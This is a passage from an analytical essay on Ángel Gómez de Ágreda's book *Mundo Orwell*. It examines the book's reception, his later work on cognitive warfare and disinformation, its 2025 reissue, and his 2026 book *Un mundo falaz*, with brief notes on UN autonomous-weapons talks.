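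Civilian law won't set such limits. The EU's AI Act, much like the ethics codes that Gómez de Ágreda criticised in his 2020 paper, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

In the 2020 interview, Gómez de Ágreda complained that the UN group on autonomous weapons met twice a year and was still stuck on definitions. Governments took almost seven more years to agree to start drafting rules, in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that experts now have two years to write the text, after 13 years of discussion. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the two countries prevail, the result may be much like the ethics codes that Gómez de Ágreda dismissed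 in the same interview.

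## How was the book received, and what became of its ideas?

*Mundo Orwell* won a business prize, led to interviews and talks for its author, and was reissued six years later. Critical assessments are much rarer than publicity. The most flattering comment comes from its publisher, Ariel, which called the book's readability "worthy of praise" and repeated the phrase for the reissue. Ariel's parent group, Planeta, also advertised the translation and film rights under the English title *Orwell World*, so it evidently hoped to sell the book abroad.

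None of this shows what ordinary readers thought, and nor does the praise that filled Gómez de Ágreda's own social networks.

### The business prize

A 2021 biography from the Ateneo de Madrid, a private cultural society, says that *Mundo Orwell* won the prize for best business book of the year from Know Square, a Spanish knowledge-sharing network. Speakers and authors usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is weak confirmation, but few people would invent a prize because the claim is easy to check.

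Know Square interprets the business category loosely, which may explain its business prize for an essay about freedom in which companies do much of the damage. According to Hablamos de Libros's report on the 2022 award, the prize recognises good publishing in books that can add value to business. That year's winner, announced at the Madrid Book Fair, was Claudio F. González's *El gran sueño de China*, about China's use of innovation and technology and the long-term effects on the rest of the world. González said he wanted to help people understand how the country works, particularly those whose jobs have an international side.

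A colonel's book about data, cyberattacks and great powers fits well next to that one. The prize suggests that people in business found *Mundo Orwell* useful, which is believable, since any company with customers' data has to worry about theft. The prize is much weaker evidence that Gómez de Ágreda is right about freedom, because a jury looking for value to companies has no particular reason to examine that argument.

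### An interview about war

The interview that Fundación Pablo VI published also appeared in the Catholic weekly *Alfa y Omega* on 6 February 2020. Interviews are mostly publicity, and the foundation had ties to both people in this one. Sandra Várez González, the interviewer, was its communications director, and Gómez de Ágreda sat on the expert committee of its seminar on people's digital footprints.

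She barely gives an opinion of the book, but her questions are revealing. She begins by asking whether AI could cause an apocalyptic Third World War. Her next three questions are about autonomous weapons, including how they differ from the drone that had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani a month earlier. She first mentions the book in her fifth question, which is about the invisible war. She doesn't ask about social networks and personal data until the ninth of her ten questions, and even then she asks what part they play "in this technological war". She never asks about the survival manual promised in the subtitle.

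Gómez de Ágreda readily went along with this. He compared the advantage that algorithms and masses of data give an army to the arrival of iron weapons. He also adapted a remark attributed to Einstein, that the fourth world war would be fought with sticks and stones, by saying that the third will be fought that way once each side has destroyed the other's digital capacity. He said that without the internet "we would go back to the caves".

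That is an exaggeration, since people ran hospitals, banks and armies without the internet well into the 1990s. Losing it suddenly would still be worse than never having had it, because few organisations have kept the older systems they would need to fall back on. But he had warned against this kind of dramatic claim in his cybersecurity article the year before.

His answer about Spain has even less to do with a reader's habits. He said the country had excellent cyber defence professionals, though few of them, and that they were training the rest of the armed forces, working with allies and industry, and developing Spain's own capabilities. These are sensible priorities for a defence ministry, but they offer little practical help to someone worried about a smartphone.

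Várez González challenged him properly once, when she asked why autonomous weapons are so dangerous if AI might make them more precise and reduce civilian casualties. She didn't press him as hard on his larger claims about the public. When he said that "our system of values and governance" is incompatible with the new reality, she moved on to Europe's place in the technological race. That is a startling claim from a serving officer in a democracy, and a critic would have asked which values he meant and what should replace them.

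### A Chilean review

Canepa Brandt came closer to judging the book itself. His review appeared in April 2025, six years after the first edition, in *Escenarios Actuales*, the journal of the Chilean army's centre for military studies. He was a political science graduate who had been an intern at the centre the year before, and the journal printed his four-page review as recommended reading, so it was unlikely to be hostile.

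He calls the analysis profound and considers the survival manuals one of the most interesting parts of the book. He recommends it to anyone who wants to understand more deeply how new technologies affect people and their relations with their surroundings. He thinks Gómez de Ágreda wants readers to take an active part in shaping the digital future. The book he describes is very different from the one *Alfa y Omega* asked about, and probably closer to the subtitle.

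Canepa Brandt raises no objections. He accepts that technology has gradually turned leisure into "a weapon of social control" without asking how well this control works, the part of the argument that most needs evidence. He likes the advice but doesn't ask whether it would help anyone.

He seems to soften the book on one point. After reporting its charge against state systems of control, he remarks that guaranteeing people's safety usually means restricting certain freedoms for the sake of peace, and that candidates for public office make this plain in their speeches. This looks like his own comment. It turns the book's accusation against governments into a normal trade-off between safety and freedom, which Gómez de Ágreda would presumably describe less calmly.

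Canepa Brandt's review also says that drones became a fundamental tool in the war in Ukraine because they are effective and cheap, and he expects autonomous machines to matter more and more. These observations and the forecast are his own, not the book's. They don't confirm what the book says about autonomous weapons either, because human pilots were still steering most of the drones in Ukraine when he wrote.

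### From the reader's phone to the nation's defence

Gómez de Ágreda had made the turn towards war himself by October 2019, so interviewers should not be blamed for it. His talk that month at a TEDx event in Spain, *War Within the People* (Gómez, 2019), presented the world of information as a battlefield. The organisers' description mentions a world of headlines, companies that own people's data and an invisible conflict that everyone faces. The title, which places the war inside people, probably plays on "war amongst the people", the British general Rupert Smith's phrase for modern conflicts in which armies fight among civilians.

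Armed forces were developing similar ideas. Spain's 2018 military doctrine already listed the cognitive sphere as a domain of operations, alongside land, sea, aerospace and cyberspace. From about 2020, the term "cognitive warfare" spread through NATO circles as a name for operations that aim to change how a population thinks and decides. *Mundo Orwell* explained to the general public something that officers were already discussing. Gómez de Ágreda deserves credit for explaining it early and in plain language, but he didn't originate it, and the military's later interest is weak evidence that his book influenced anyone.

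His own later work was mostly for specialists. He wrote the 2023 taxonomy of AI in conflicts with Flores Vivar and colleagues at Madrid's Complutense University, and it appeared in a communication studies journal. *Desinformación y defensa* (Aguado, de Haro de San Mateo et al., 2024) brought together media researchers and military experts. Gómez de Ágreda was one of its four editors and co-wrote the introduction, the conclusion and the opening chapter, which is about the actors, strategies and "value networks" behind disinformation. Other chapters cover the history of disinformation, the industry that produces it, its use in recent military operations and the response to cognitive warfare.

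In 2020, Gómez de Ágreda counted everyone as an actor in the invisible war. The 2024 book is much more definite about who is fighting. Its publisher's summary describes disinformation as a strategic process that states and allied organisations use to distort a society's perceptions and make it harder for that society to decide in its own interest, a definition that no longer covers ordinary advertising.

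The conclusion also refers to "foreign information manipulation and interference", the label that the European Union's diplomatic service uses. The EU applies it to manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, most of which is legal. This label is an improvement on calling any change of will an act of war, because investigators can look for fake accounts and hidden coordination without having to decide whether each message is true.

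But the narrower definition leaves out a lot of what worried him in 2019. It doesn't cover a feed that hides news because users scroll past it, or a fitness band that reveals its owner's health, because neither is an operation by a foreign state. The new framework is better for deciding when a country is under attack, but worse for explaining how ordinary platforms affect their users in everyday use.

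The survival manuals were for people who wanted to protect themselves, but the 2024 conclusion also makes the citizen part of the country's protection. Its title presents a "culture of defence and security" as the guarantee against disinformation, and the Spanish government uses "culture of defence" to mean public understanding of defence and support for it. Aguado and colleagues evidently see the danger, because in the summary they insist on a democratic culture with the citizen's sovereignty at its centre, and on a healthy news system as well as a capable defence policy. Putting media scholars and officers in the same book is a reasonable start, but it doesn't settle who should decide, in a bitter domestic argument, which side is repeating foreign propaganda and which is merely wrong.

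By September 2025 he was also writing for companies. *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial en la guerra* (León, Ramírez and Gómez, 2025) covers cognitive war and hybrid war, which mixes military pressure with means such as cyberattacks and propaganda. One of its first topics is technology as a geopolitical weapon. The paper accompanies a report on AI in the defence sector for a Spanish forum of innovative companies. His co-authors were an emeritus professor of the Technical University of Madrid and an analyst at the defence ministry's institute for strategic studies.

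León and colleagues list him as a retired colonel and the director of Europavia Middle East, part of an aerospace and defence company. His recent warnings therefore come from someone who works in an industry that benefits when governments take the threats he describes seriously. He held his views on the invisible war long before he took the job, so there is no reason to think it produced them.

### The reissue and "Un mundo falaz"

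When Ariel reissued Gómez de Ágreda's first book, it cut both the remark about a survival manual and an appeal to responsibility from the sales copy. The 2019 text said it was close to "a moral imperative" to take responsibility for building a better world, and that the alternative was to end up in a *Mundo Orwell*. The 2025 text mentions only a need to redirect the world, without saying who should do it.

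The reissue came out nine months after the anniversary it was meant to mark, which fell in January 2025. It appeared less than four months before *Un mundo falaz*, and Ariel used the same author biography for both books, listing cognitive warfare among his specialities. Preparing readers for the new book was probably at least as important a reason for the reissue as the anniversary.

*Un mundo falaz*, roughly "a deceptive world", came out on 25 February 2026. According to Ariel's summary, Gómez de Ágreda examines the hidden mechanisms that shape people's view of the present, from cognitive manipulation to the contest for digital, military and economic dominance. He also covers changes in global governance, the rise of Asia and the decline of the "classical democracies". The book includes case studies and contributions from international experts. Asia's larger role in the book is consistent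 with his earlier postings as defence attaché in Seoul and Tokyo.

The new book's summary offers a "compass" for understanding a complex world, whereas the 2019 summary offered tools for surviving in it. The book may still contain practical advice, though it is hard to see what an individual reader could do about the rise of Asia, and Ariel no longer uses such advice as a selling point.

Some of the book's premises have hardly changed. The summary still says that technology and disinformation shape people's perception "without our realising", which was the idea behind the invisible war in 2019. Ariel published it nine months before Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had barely changed people's opinions. Gómez de Ágreda could not have taken that result into account, but anyone reading the book now should.

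Technology companies have become more prominent in his argument. In the 2019 talk he already said they owned people's data, but he placed them alongside states, careless users and hostile powers. In September 2026 the left-leaning news site El Plural used his claim about the absolute power of three of them as the headline of its interview with him. The claim is strange from someone who had spent years describing how states manipulate populations, because if three companies had absolute control over reality, hostile governments would need their permission to spread propaganda. A more defensible version would be that a few companies own the channels through which states, parties and everyone else now have to reach the public, and that they can change the rules without asking anyone.

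El Plural adds that, in the book, he analyses how algorithms take away "our cognitive sovereignty". The phrase could mean each person's control over their own mind, which is the individual autonomy that *Mundo Orwell* set out to defend. It could also mean a nation's control over the information that reaches its population, which is closer to what he wanted for the state in his 2019 article on national security. These two aims call for conflicting remedies. Protecting a person's autonomy means giving them more say over their feed, including the freedom to follow foreign sources that a government protecting its national sovereignty may want to block.
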